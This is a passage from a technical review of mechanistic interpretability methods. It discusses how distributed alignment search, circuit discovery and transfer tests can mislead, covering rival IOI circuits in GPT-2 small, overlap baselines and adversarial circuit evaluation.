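Early versions of the method required researchers to guess where each variable was. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that a wrong guess can miss real structure. Distributed alignment search (DAS) avoids much of the guesswork and can find variables spread over many neurons by learning a rotation of the activation space. It swaps one or a few of the rotated coordinates, rotates back, and uses gradient descent to find the rotation that makes the model agree with the algorithm most often.

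DAS searches for high scores, so a high score is partly a result of that search. The search could have found a variable the model uses, or some other way to push the model towards the required answer.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how the second can happen. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as

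y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

so y always equals x. The signal travels through h₃. Nothing reads h₁, so it is disconnected. The output does read h₂, but h₂ is always zero, so it is dormant.

Suppose a researcher patches from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1. Replacing h₃ gives hidden values of (1, 0, 5) and the expected output of 5. But patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ also gives 5. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁, and the patch adds half of this difference to each of h₁ and h₂. This gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. Judged by the network's output, this direction carries x as well as h₃ does, although the unpatched network never sends anything through it.

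Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. On IOI sentences, the S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and the name movers read it. The MLP block in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Using DAS, Makelov and colleagues nevertheless found a direction among the block's hidden neurons that appeared to carry the position. They patched this direction, the whole block, and a direction in the residual stream, each from sentences with the two names in the opposite order.

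| What they patched | Average reduction in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the direction in the MLP block had a large effect, yet patching the entire block, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that can't affect the block's output. At least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on the output, because the block projects 3,072 hidden values down to 768. Makelov and colleagues regard the residual stream direction as a success, and further experiments on the mechanism supported it.

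Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the same check to h₃, the direction in the toy network that everyone agrees is genuine. Part of it is disconnected too, in the sense that raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would wrongly reject h₃. They also argue that DAS found nothing, because it flipped only 4.2% of predictions in a model that gets 91.6% of them right. In their earlier study of a larger model, accuracies were around 85%.

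Makelov and colleagues' paper contains a partial answer to the second point. Several components usually contribute to the same signal, so a component that consistently removes about half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone. Wu and colleagues' first point is harder to dismiss. If a direction loses its effect without the disconnected part, that alone can't show that the direction is spurious.

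The result for the whole block is better evidence. Makelov and colleagues offer an equivalent description, in which the block contains two subspaces that both carry the position and normally cancel out, and patching only one stops them from cancelling. Wu and colleagues say they would find well-supported cases of this interesting as evidence of latent causal structure. But someone who wants to know how GPT-2 small answers on an ordinary run needs to know that the two cancel, and a high score for one subspace doesn't show that. Checking for this by also patching the whole component takes little extra work.

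### Alignment maps that fit anything

DAS assumes that a rotation is enough to expose a variable. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and some networks may store variables in more complicated ways. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map from activations to variables can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that no two inputs produce the same hidden state and that, for each possible output, every layer has some hidden state that can produce it.

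The conditions suggest why this works. If every input has its own hidden state, a sufficiently flexible map can identify both inputs in a swap, compute the algorithm's answer, and supply a hidden state that makes the network give that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher wants to attribute to the network.

The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so they also tried to learn one. They used a simple IOI algorithm whose single variable records the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm almost perfectly matched Pythia models that were randomly initialised and had learned nothing. It also matched small trained models that can't do the task, though less closely. In a separate experiment on a yes-or-no task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, a flexible map reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network. One of the algorithms they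 tried for that task stayed near 50% with every map, which they attribute to the maps' limited capacity.

They call this the dilemma. Simple maps may miss variables that the model uses, flexible maps can find variables that it doesn't use, and there is no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be. Two of their results suggest ways to limit the problem. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. The flexible map failed when the test sentences used names that were absent from training. Trying the search on an untrained model and trying the finished map on new kinds of input would therefore both catch this sort of overfitting.

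*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to store a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. This is only a weak reason to stay with linear maps, because most searches have assumed linearity and would probably have missed such a case.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that linear maps can also mislead, by joining two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output. Neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant. As a deliberately absurd test, they looked in Pythia-1b for a variable that makes verbs singular after "man" and plural after "woman". They found one that worked well under intervention, although English has no such rule and the model doesn't follow it.

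The carry in two-digit addition is a more plausible variable, and *MIB* had proposed it as a candidate. Rotations failed to find it in Llama-3.1-8B, but a slightly more flexible linear map succeeded. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues ablated the two-dimensional subspace it found, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% both before ablation and after ablating random subspaces of the same size. The model therefore hardly needs this subspace to add, even though swapping values within it changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. The researchers acknowledge that self-repair could be hiding some of the subspace's importance.

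### How networks compose permutations

Tests can also support an explanation that is right about what a network represents but wrong about how the network uses it. Researchers have disagreed about this in small networks trained on group composition. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, plus an inverse for each. The usual example is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes the standard task, in which the network trains on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs and must work out the combined result for the other 8,640.

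In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) trained networks on this task from 50 random starting points. The networks memorised the training pairs early and suddenly learned to generalise much later. The paper proposes that the networks use representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. On this account, a network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them to get the matrix for ab, and scores each candidate answer c by how well its matrix matches. The paper supports this account with evidence from the networks' outputs and weights, and with ablations.

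*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) gives a different account of the same kind of network. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup. For example, the 24 rearrangements that send object 1 to place 3 form a coset. If b sends object 1 to place 3, and a sends whatever is in place 3 to place 5, then doing b and then a sends object 1 to place 5. A network can compute this fact about the answer by detecting which cosets a and b belong to, without multiplying any matrices. Enough such facts together determine the answer.

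The earlier tests had trouble telling these two accounts apart because they share a lot of mathematics. A rearrangement can be represented as a 5 × 5 grid of zeros and ones, with a 1 marking the place each object goes to. "Sends object 1 to place 3" is a single entry in that grid. A network that uses cosets can therefore have weights that look like parts of a representation, and removing that representation will damage the network. Its scores can also follow the pattern that matrix multiplication predicts, since matching two grids means counting the objects that both rearrangements send to the same place.

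Evidence from individual neurons changed the account. Stander and colleagues found that neurons treat the members of a coset alike, which the coset account predicts and matrix multiplication doesn't require. No evidence about which representations a network uses could have settled the question.

Later theory still uses representations. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses training on arbitrary finite groups and describes neurons that each concentrate on particular spectral components, which are associated with different representations. This fits both accounts, so it doesn't establish how the neurons combine a and b. Causal scrubbing could help if the hypothesis specified that step. One commenter on Redwood's post wrote a version of the test for group composition and for modular addition, its simplest kind. They reported that the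 explanation of modular addition held up quite well, but gave no result for the other groups.

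## Comparing rival circuits

A circuit can pass every test described so far even if other circuits would pass too. Researchers usually stop searching once they find one good circuit, so published work rarely shows how many others exist. In a very small network, they can check every possible circuit.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for circuits in networks that compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every subgraph of it as a standalone network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

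Méloux and colleagues then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, and often found more than one. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", but an AND gate if the cutoff is 1.5. They accepted any set of labels that stayed consistent with the activations from layer to layer, and found an average of 535.8 sets per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

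Starting from the algorithm didn't identify a single explanation. Researchers wrote two different formulas for XOR and searched the network for places to map each one so that every interchange intervention would agree with the formula. They found such placements for both formulas, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

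These counts probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues required the circuits to be accurate but didn't require every part to be necessary, so many of the 85 perfect circuits may just be others with useless edges added. But AND and OR are incompatible readings of the same neuron, and Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate.

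In their view, whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can accept several explanations if each works. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs needs stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They also acknowledge that the evidence may never single out one explanation. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

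### Two IOI circuits with 96 edges in common

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can make a search avoid the ones it has already found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, learned a mask over the edges of GPT-2 small and added a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. For IOI, this gave two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, with only 96 edges in common (a Jaccard overlap of 0.041). With all other edges set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence. Removing either circuit from the model cut accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

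Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many distinct mechanisms for the same task, all active in ordinary runs. They distinguish these from backup heads, which take over only after damage.

Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, but the model can no longer do the task. This is hard to reconcile with the second circuit being a separate mechanism, which should have kept working. Either the 96 shared edges include something both circuits need, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit once the first is removed.

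The shared edges seem to matter. Across 20 searches, the circuits used 7,382 different edges, and only 11 appeared in all of them. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all 20, though Chen and colleagues call the overlap negligible. A circuit made of only those 11 edges gets over 90% of the sentences right, and one made of only three of them gets 86.7%.

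The three edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of a head in layer 10, then to the output. That head is one of the two negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit. With nothing entering its query and key, it can't attend selectively, so it presumably averages over the whole sentence. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the scores of names would lower "John" more. If so, this small circuit solves the task by counting names, which is not the method Wang and colleagues describe. A search that sets everything else to zero can find a method that the model's parts can carry out but the model doesn't rely on.

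Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges aren't essential. Removing any one of them from the intact model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. This is odd for a chain, where cutting one link should stop whatever passes along it. When they excluded all three edges from the search, they found no circuit above 80% on the full task. They did find good circuits without these edges when they split the sentences by the order of the names and searched each half separately.

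The number of rivals also depends on how much a circuit has to reproduce. With Edge Pruning, a different mask-learning method, the lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 0.064 when the search only had to get the name right, and 0.340 when it had to match the model's whole output distribution. ACDC circuits also changed when Chen and colleagues varied the order in which the search visited the heads in each layer. With counterfactual replacement values, these circuits averaged 353 edges and had 174 edges in common.

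### Circuits for rare and common words

Makou and colleagues also found many circuits for one task, but they interpreted the result differently, as many circuits for one mechanism. (Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers.) The prompt in their copying task has five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. The rule is the same whichever words appear, so there is little reason to expect different mechanisms for different words.

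The 75 circuits came from running ACDC three times per condition, with fresh words each time, on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Four of the five conditions each used words from one band of frequency in the models' training data, with word length matched across bands. The fifth, a control, mixed words from all four bands.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Share of circuit accuracy kept by edges found in all five conditions | Share of the other edges' benefit that carries over to other bands |
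|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

The circuits look slightly specialised when compared by their edges. In every model, circuits from the same band overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words are bigger. Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation because the circuits perform only 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points better on their own band than on other bands.

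The edges that appear in all five conditions aren't enough to do the task well, especially in the largest model, but those that appear in at least three recover at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model with more than 70 million parameters. Edges found in only one condition look mostly like noise, since about nine in ten of them appear in just one of the three extractions.

For the last column of the table, Makou and colleagues say they added only the edges unique to one condition to the shared core. However, the gains they report equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, so they seem to have added everything outside the core. The column is therefore good evidence that whole circuits transfer, but weak evidence about the unique edges.

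Averaging also obscures an asymmetry. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands score 92.1% on more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands score only 71.7% on rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the larger rare-word circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller common-word circuits. Even if size explains the asymmetry, the smaller circuits lack something that helps with rare words.

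Another of their tests is less informative than it looks. They moved the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In models above 70 million parameters, the answer matched the prompt the stream came from at least 94% of the time, as often as it did for swaps within a band. But they report this for the layer where the swap works best, which is late in every model (layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M). By then, the stream probably contains the answer already, so the swap would work however the model had found it.

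Makou and colleagues built a positive control, because transfer tests prove little if they can't detect a real difference. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, chosen by the first token of the prompt. Under one rule, the model finds an earlier occurrence of a word and copies what followed it. Under the other, it ignores the prompt and answers from a memorised table. In six models, they confirmed by ablation that copying relied on the later attention heads and recall on the later MLP blocks.

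Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Same-rule circuits also transferred almost perfectly, while the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. So the method can detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show the method would detect competing mechanisms in an ordinary pretrained model, where the differences may be subtler.

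A repeat of the main analyses on subject-verb agreement used another 75 circuits. These also transferred well, though Pythia-410M kept a statistically significant own-band advantage of 1.9 points. The circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger this time, and the transfer asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

### Keeping nodes or keeping edges

Miller and colleagues had warned that keeping all the connections of a circuit's nodes can inflate its score. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge of the nodes, rather than only the edges shared by all five conditions, raised accuracy by 85 percentage points in Pythia-1.4B and 22 in Pythia-70M. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was about 12% with only the shared edges and everything else ablated, and about 97% with all the outgoing edges active.

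The 85 points apply to a core known to be incomplete. A full ACDC circuit in the same model scores 88% at the edge level, so keeping extra edges could add at most 12 points. A node-level test can make a broken circuit look whole. It also can't distinguish rival circuits that have the same heads but different connections. Makou and colleagues recommend reporting the edge-level score first and treating the node-level score as an upper bound.

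### What an overlap score depends on

Jaccard overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. Two random circuits that each contain a fraction p of the edges will have an overlap of about p/(2 − p). The Pythia-70M circuits contain 31% of the model's edges, so chance would give about 0.18. The Pythia-1.4B circuits contain 2.8%, so chance would give about 0.014. The larger model's between-band overlap of 0.366 is less than half the smaller model's 0.763, but it is about 26 times the chance level, compared with about 4 times for the smaller model.

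A difference in size also lowers the overlap between two circuits. If one circuit contains the whole of another and is twice as large, their overlap is only 0.5, even though they don't conflict.

Pooling data from several models can also create a pattern that no single model shows. Across all five Pythia models, Makou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the size of a circuit and the share of its edges found in every condition, but the average correlation within individual models was 0.01.

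*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) gives an example of how an arbitrary rule can produce overlap. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. One was an ordinary model, and in another 75% of the weights were zero. They ranked each model's 1,024 attention heads by the number of circuit connections passing through them, then compared the ten highest-ranked heads from each model.

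The overlap between the heads picked in the two models was 0.666, equivalent to sharing eight heads out of ten. But many heads had the same number of connections, and the code broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads, so it tended to pick the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random without changing the circuits, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a head in ten.

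Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline that took the groups' scores into account. A high score can be just as uninformative if the baseline is also high. Extracting a circuit twice from the same sparse model gave an overlap of about 0.8, but the random baseline was 0.75 to 0.77. A similar score in the ordinary model was better evidence of stability, because the baseline was only about 0.6.

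The kind of graph also matters. Sheng and Fu extracted a compact circuit, a wider graph that includes the parts reading from and writing to the residual stream, and a graph pruned to a fixed loss. They avoid comparing one kind with another because the nodes and selection rules differ. Within each kind, the order of the training conditions by circuit size stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented queries and keys differently. They caution that a stable size doesn't mean the search has found the same components.

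### Deciding whether rivals are different mechanisms

The results above suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to make a claim about mechanism:

1. Extract the circuit several times, using fresh prompts and varying arbitrary settings such as the search order. Makou and colleagues suggest at least three runs, and five for models with a billion parameters or more.
2. Keep the edges that recur in most runs. Requiring an edge to appear in every run is too strict if the model has interchangeable routes.
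3. Test the resulting circuit at the edge level. This is necessary because a majority vote can fail too. If the model can use any of three edges and each run keeps one at random, each edge appears in about a third of the runs and the vote discards all three.
4. Run each rival on the others' prompts, and ablate the parts that differ.

An experiment by Sheng and Fu shows that a large structural difference between circuits does not always affect behaviour. They took the circuit for a proof that combines rules and ablated only the nodes missing from the circuits for the same rules used alone. In a sparse model trained with reinforcement learning, ablating 20,509 such nodes cut accuracy on one type of combined proof from 97.5% to 29.5%, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed at 100%. In a sparse model with only supervised training, ablating 30,362 such nodes had no effect on the same type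 of proof.

Rival circuits that pass these tests equally well may still be partial descriptions of one mechanism. For example, if a model has two interchangeable name-copying heads, a search may return one head on one run and the other on the next, although the full mechanism includes both. Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits might differ: the search is unstable, several minimal subgraphs can express the same computation, or the model contains several independent pathways. They think their results support the first two and are only consistent with the third.

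Transfer shows that two circuits give the right answers on the same prompts, but two different algorithms could do that, so it can't prove that there is only one mechanism. Whether two circuits count as the same mechanism also depends on the level of description. "Find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next" may fit all 75 copying circuits, while a description of which heads pass information to which others would not.

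Testing whether rival circuits are independent pathways requires ablating them separately and together. If they are independent, the model should still perform the task after losing either one, but not after losing both. Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits fail the first half of this test, but their shared edges complicate the result because removing one circuit also damages the other. A cleaner experiment would remove only the 1,062 edges that are in the first circuit but not the second. This would leave the second circuit intact, so if accuracy still collapsed, that circuit could hardly count as an independent way of doing the task.

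## Testing a circuit on other inputs

Makou and colleagues extracted copying circuits with rare words and with common words. The circuits had different edges but largely worked on each other's prompts. However, those prompts all had the same layout and differed only in their words. A circuit that explains how the model does the task should also be faithful on prompts that present the task in other ways.

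A transfer test extracts a circuit from one set of prompts and measures its faithfulness on another set that poses the same task. Researchers can vary the wording, length, subject matter or difficulty. For example, they can end an IOI prompt with "John was given a drink by", add a sentence in the middle, replace the names with "Person X" and "Person Y", or involve three people. Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a failure.

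The model must still be able to do the task on the new prompts. GPT-2 small gets 98.8% of two-person IOI sentences right in one common format but only 60.8% of three-person ones, and a circuit can hardly explain an ability that the model mostly lacks. Researchers also need to know how well a circuit extracted from the new prompts would do. To test a circuit from set A on set B, they can compute

shortfall = (faithfulness on B of the circuit from B) − (faithfulness on B of the circuit from A)

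If B's own circuit scores only 0.60, a score of 0.55 for A's circuit is a success.

### The worst prompts in the original set

A circuit can fail even on prompts like those used to find it. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such failures in the published circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, giving a million pairs. They resampled everything outside the circuit and measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's.

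They also ran a milder version with matched pairs. For IOI, a matched replacement keeps the original sentence's place and object but changes the names.

| Circuit | Pairing | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
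| Greater-Than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-Than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the harsher pairing on the ground that Wang and colleagues' explanation of IOI never mentions the place or the object, so replacing them shouldn't matter. But the pairing affects the results at least as much as the choice between average and worst case. The mean IOI divergence with any pairing is higher than the divergence of 99.9% of matched pairs.

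Some of the worst cases don't count as failures under the original score, the logit difference. Given "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model's top answer is "Tiffany". With one replacement sentence, the circuit's top three answers are "them", "the" and "Tiffany". The divergence is 14.03, but the circuit still ranks Tiffany above Sean, and the logit difference compares only those two names.

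The failures on matched pairs are harder to excuse. In the ten matched pairs where the circuit does worst, its top answer is always the giver's name. In one of them, Stephen and Jacob have fun at the house, and the prompt ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model answers "Stephen", but the circuit answers "Jacob".

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts and become active when the object is romantic. When they grouped the unmatched pairs by object, "kiss" and "necklace" did especially badly, although some other objects also did poorly. Seven of the ten worst matched pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, but all ten also contain the phrase "had a lot of fun at", and in four of them the giver is Rachel. The cause could be the wording or the names as well as the object, and nobody has identified the dormant parts.

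For docstrings, seven of the ten worst unmatched pairs have the same replacement prompt, which contains a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit outputs "file", which doesn't appear in the original prompt. The replaced activations evidently introduced it, a kind of harm Li and Janson call spoofing. Even so, this could only happen because components outside the circuit can influence the answer.

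The Greater-Than circuit held up best. Even in the ten cases where it matched the full model worst, its top answers were all valid. However, it didn't reproduce the model's preference for round numbers. After "The sanctions lasted from the year 1520 to 15", the model's top answers are 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22.

A worst-case claim requires testing enough prompts. If a researcher draws 59 prompts at random, the chance that all of them fall below the 95th percentile of divergence is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. The highest of the 59 values is therefore an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso generalise this calculation. To bound the 99th percentile with the same confidence, a researcher needs 1,049 independent prompts if the observed 99.5th percentile is used as the bound. No sample can bound the maximum in this way. These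 guarantees also cover only the kind of prompts sampled, and the IOI prompts here had only eight possible objects.

### Sentences that should defeat the algorithm

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote prompts on which the published explanation of IOI should fail. According to that explanation, the model discards any name that occurs twice. Their DoubleIO prompts repeat both names by inserting a remark such as "Mary was happy" just before "John gave a drink to". TripleIO prompts also insert "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary occurs three times. Discarding every repeated name leaves no answer in either type of prompt. Discarding only the most frequent name in a TripleIO prompt leaves John, but the correct answer is Mary.

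Researchers measured the logit differences of GPT-2 small and the published circuit on 200 prompts of each kind, then measured those of a version of the circuit with extra edges.

| Prompts | Model | Published circuit | Circuit as a share of model | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% | 1.621 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% | 0.974 |

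The model does worse on TripleIO sentences than on ordinary ones, but the circuit scores slightly higher. On TripleIO, the model's odds for Mary over John are about 3 to 1, and the circuit's are about 24 to 1.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The published circuit specifies token positions and includes edges that carry information from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition. It has no such edges for the second "Mary", so the test replaces that information with averages. This removes any sign that "Mary" occurs twice, and the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John" every time. One S-inhibition head attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the intact model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit. Nainani and colleagues call this effect S2 Hacking, after the label S2 for the second mention of the subject.

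Restoring the missing edges, ten for each extra "Mary", lowered the circuit's logit difference to 77% of the model's on DoubleIO and 79% on TripleIO. The 26 heads stayed the same, and a new search for name movers and S-inhibition heads found the ones already in the circuit.

They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is a fair description of the heads, but the published circuit isn't faithful on these prompts, and its verbal explanation predicts that the model will fail on sentences it mostly gets right. The added edges start at a second "Mary", which an ordinary IOI sentence doesn't have, so their absence from the original study wasn't an oversight. The circuit might have transferred if it had been described in terms of "any position where a name is repeated" rather than the second "John".

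It is still unclear what determines which repeated name the model suppresses. The model does better when the sentence introduces Mary first. Nainani and colleagues suggest that a previous token head, which responds mainly to whichever name comes first, determines this, and they leave the details to future work. But a stronger signal about Mary's first mention should help later heads mark her as the repeated name, which would make the model do worse when she comes first, not better.

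### Variants of one task

Rai and colleagues tested transfer more widely, on 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, sequence completion and entity binding. In sequence completion, the model continues a repeated list of names. An entity-binding prompt lists objects and the boxes that hold them ("The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H…") and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box E contains the".

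For each variant, they extracted a circuit from 600 prompts with EAP-IG, keeping the top 5% of edges, and tested it on 200 more. They compared only variants that differ in one respect, and counted a transfer as failed when the shortfall exceeded the noise they estimated by resampling the test prompts. They studied GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on the tasks it could do reasonably well.

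| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, largely because the queried object can be in any of eight positions, which gives 28 pairs per model. The totals are therefore weak evidence about tasks in general. IOI circuits transferred in both directions in only three of 21 pairs, while sequence-completion circuits always transferred.

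The position of the queried object strongly affected how well a circuit transferred. With eight objects in eight boxes, the circuit for questions about the first object in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 0.93 faithful on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer and edge overlap both declined gradually as the positions got further apart, with overlap falling from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth. This gradual decline would fit a model that combines several mechanisms in changing proportions better than one that switches from one mechanism to another at some point in the list. Rai and colleagues cite work that found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding.

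Across the whole set, edge overlap was a poor predictor of transfer. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs where neither circuit transferred, 0.55 where one did and 0.54 where both did.

Other evidence suggests why IOI transfers so badly. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and found that the circuits form clusters, or prompt families. In GPT-2 small, the families depend strongly on which name the sentence introduces first, whereas in Pythia they depend more on the wording. One of the name movers in GPT-2 small, head 9 in layer 9, has the same role in both name orders but uses different incoming signals. A label such as "name mover" can therefore be right for both families even though an account of what guides the head is right for only one. The paper also reports that in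 mGPT, a multilingual model, some IOI signals are shared across languages and others are specific to one. However, the clusters show differences in structure, and Makou and colleagues' results show that these need not be differences in function.

### Grouping prompts before extraction

Rai and colleagues show that extracting a circuit from a varied set of prompts, one response to poor transfer, can hide the problem. They mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal numbers and extracted one circuit from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. A circuit extracted from addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and one extracted from entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition.

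The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the other two. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 15% only in the addition circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who saw only its scores could easily mistake it for one general mechanism. The same mistake could happen within a single task if the model handles some prompts differently.

Their remedy is to sort the prompts before averaging the edge scores:

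1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Group prompts with similar sets, using a standard clustering algorithm on a compressed version of the data.
4. Extract a circuit from each group.

The method easily separated different tasks. It sorted a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts in GPT-2 small into seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. The sequence-completion circuits were highly faithful on their own task and scored near zero on almost all IOI prompts, and the IOI circuits did the reverse. Circuits from random groups of prompts worked on both tasks.

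Grouping by edge scores was less successful within a task. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the groups largely matched the variants. In four of these pairs, the new circuits were also clearly faithful to different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random groups produced a visible boundary in two of the seven. In the other 129 pairs, grouping by edge scores was not consistently better than grouping at random.

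Rai and colleagues also told the algorithm how many variants to expect in these tests, because its automatic estimate split the data into too many groups. A researcher with an ordinary dataset wouldn't know this number. The groups are also only as reliable as the edge scores of individual prompts, which Méloux and colleagues found to be very noisy. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, and say researchers must still work out what each group represents and how to assign new prompts to a group.

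### Arithmetic as many small rules

Grouping assumes that each prompt mainly uses one mechanism. But in arithmetic, the model may use many small rules at once, in a different combination for each prompt. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, mainly Llama3-8B. It found a circuit in which a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the final position, where middle and late MLP blocks produce the answer. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

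Nikankin and colleagues treated what looks like one arithmetic circuit as four, one for each operation, because about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness on each operation.

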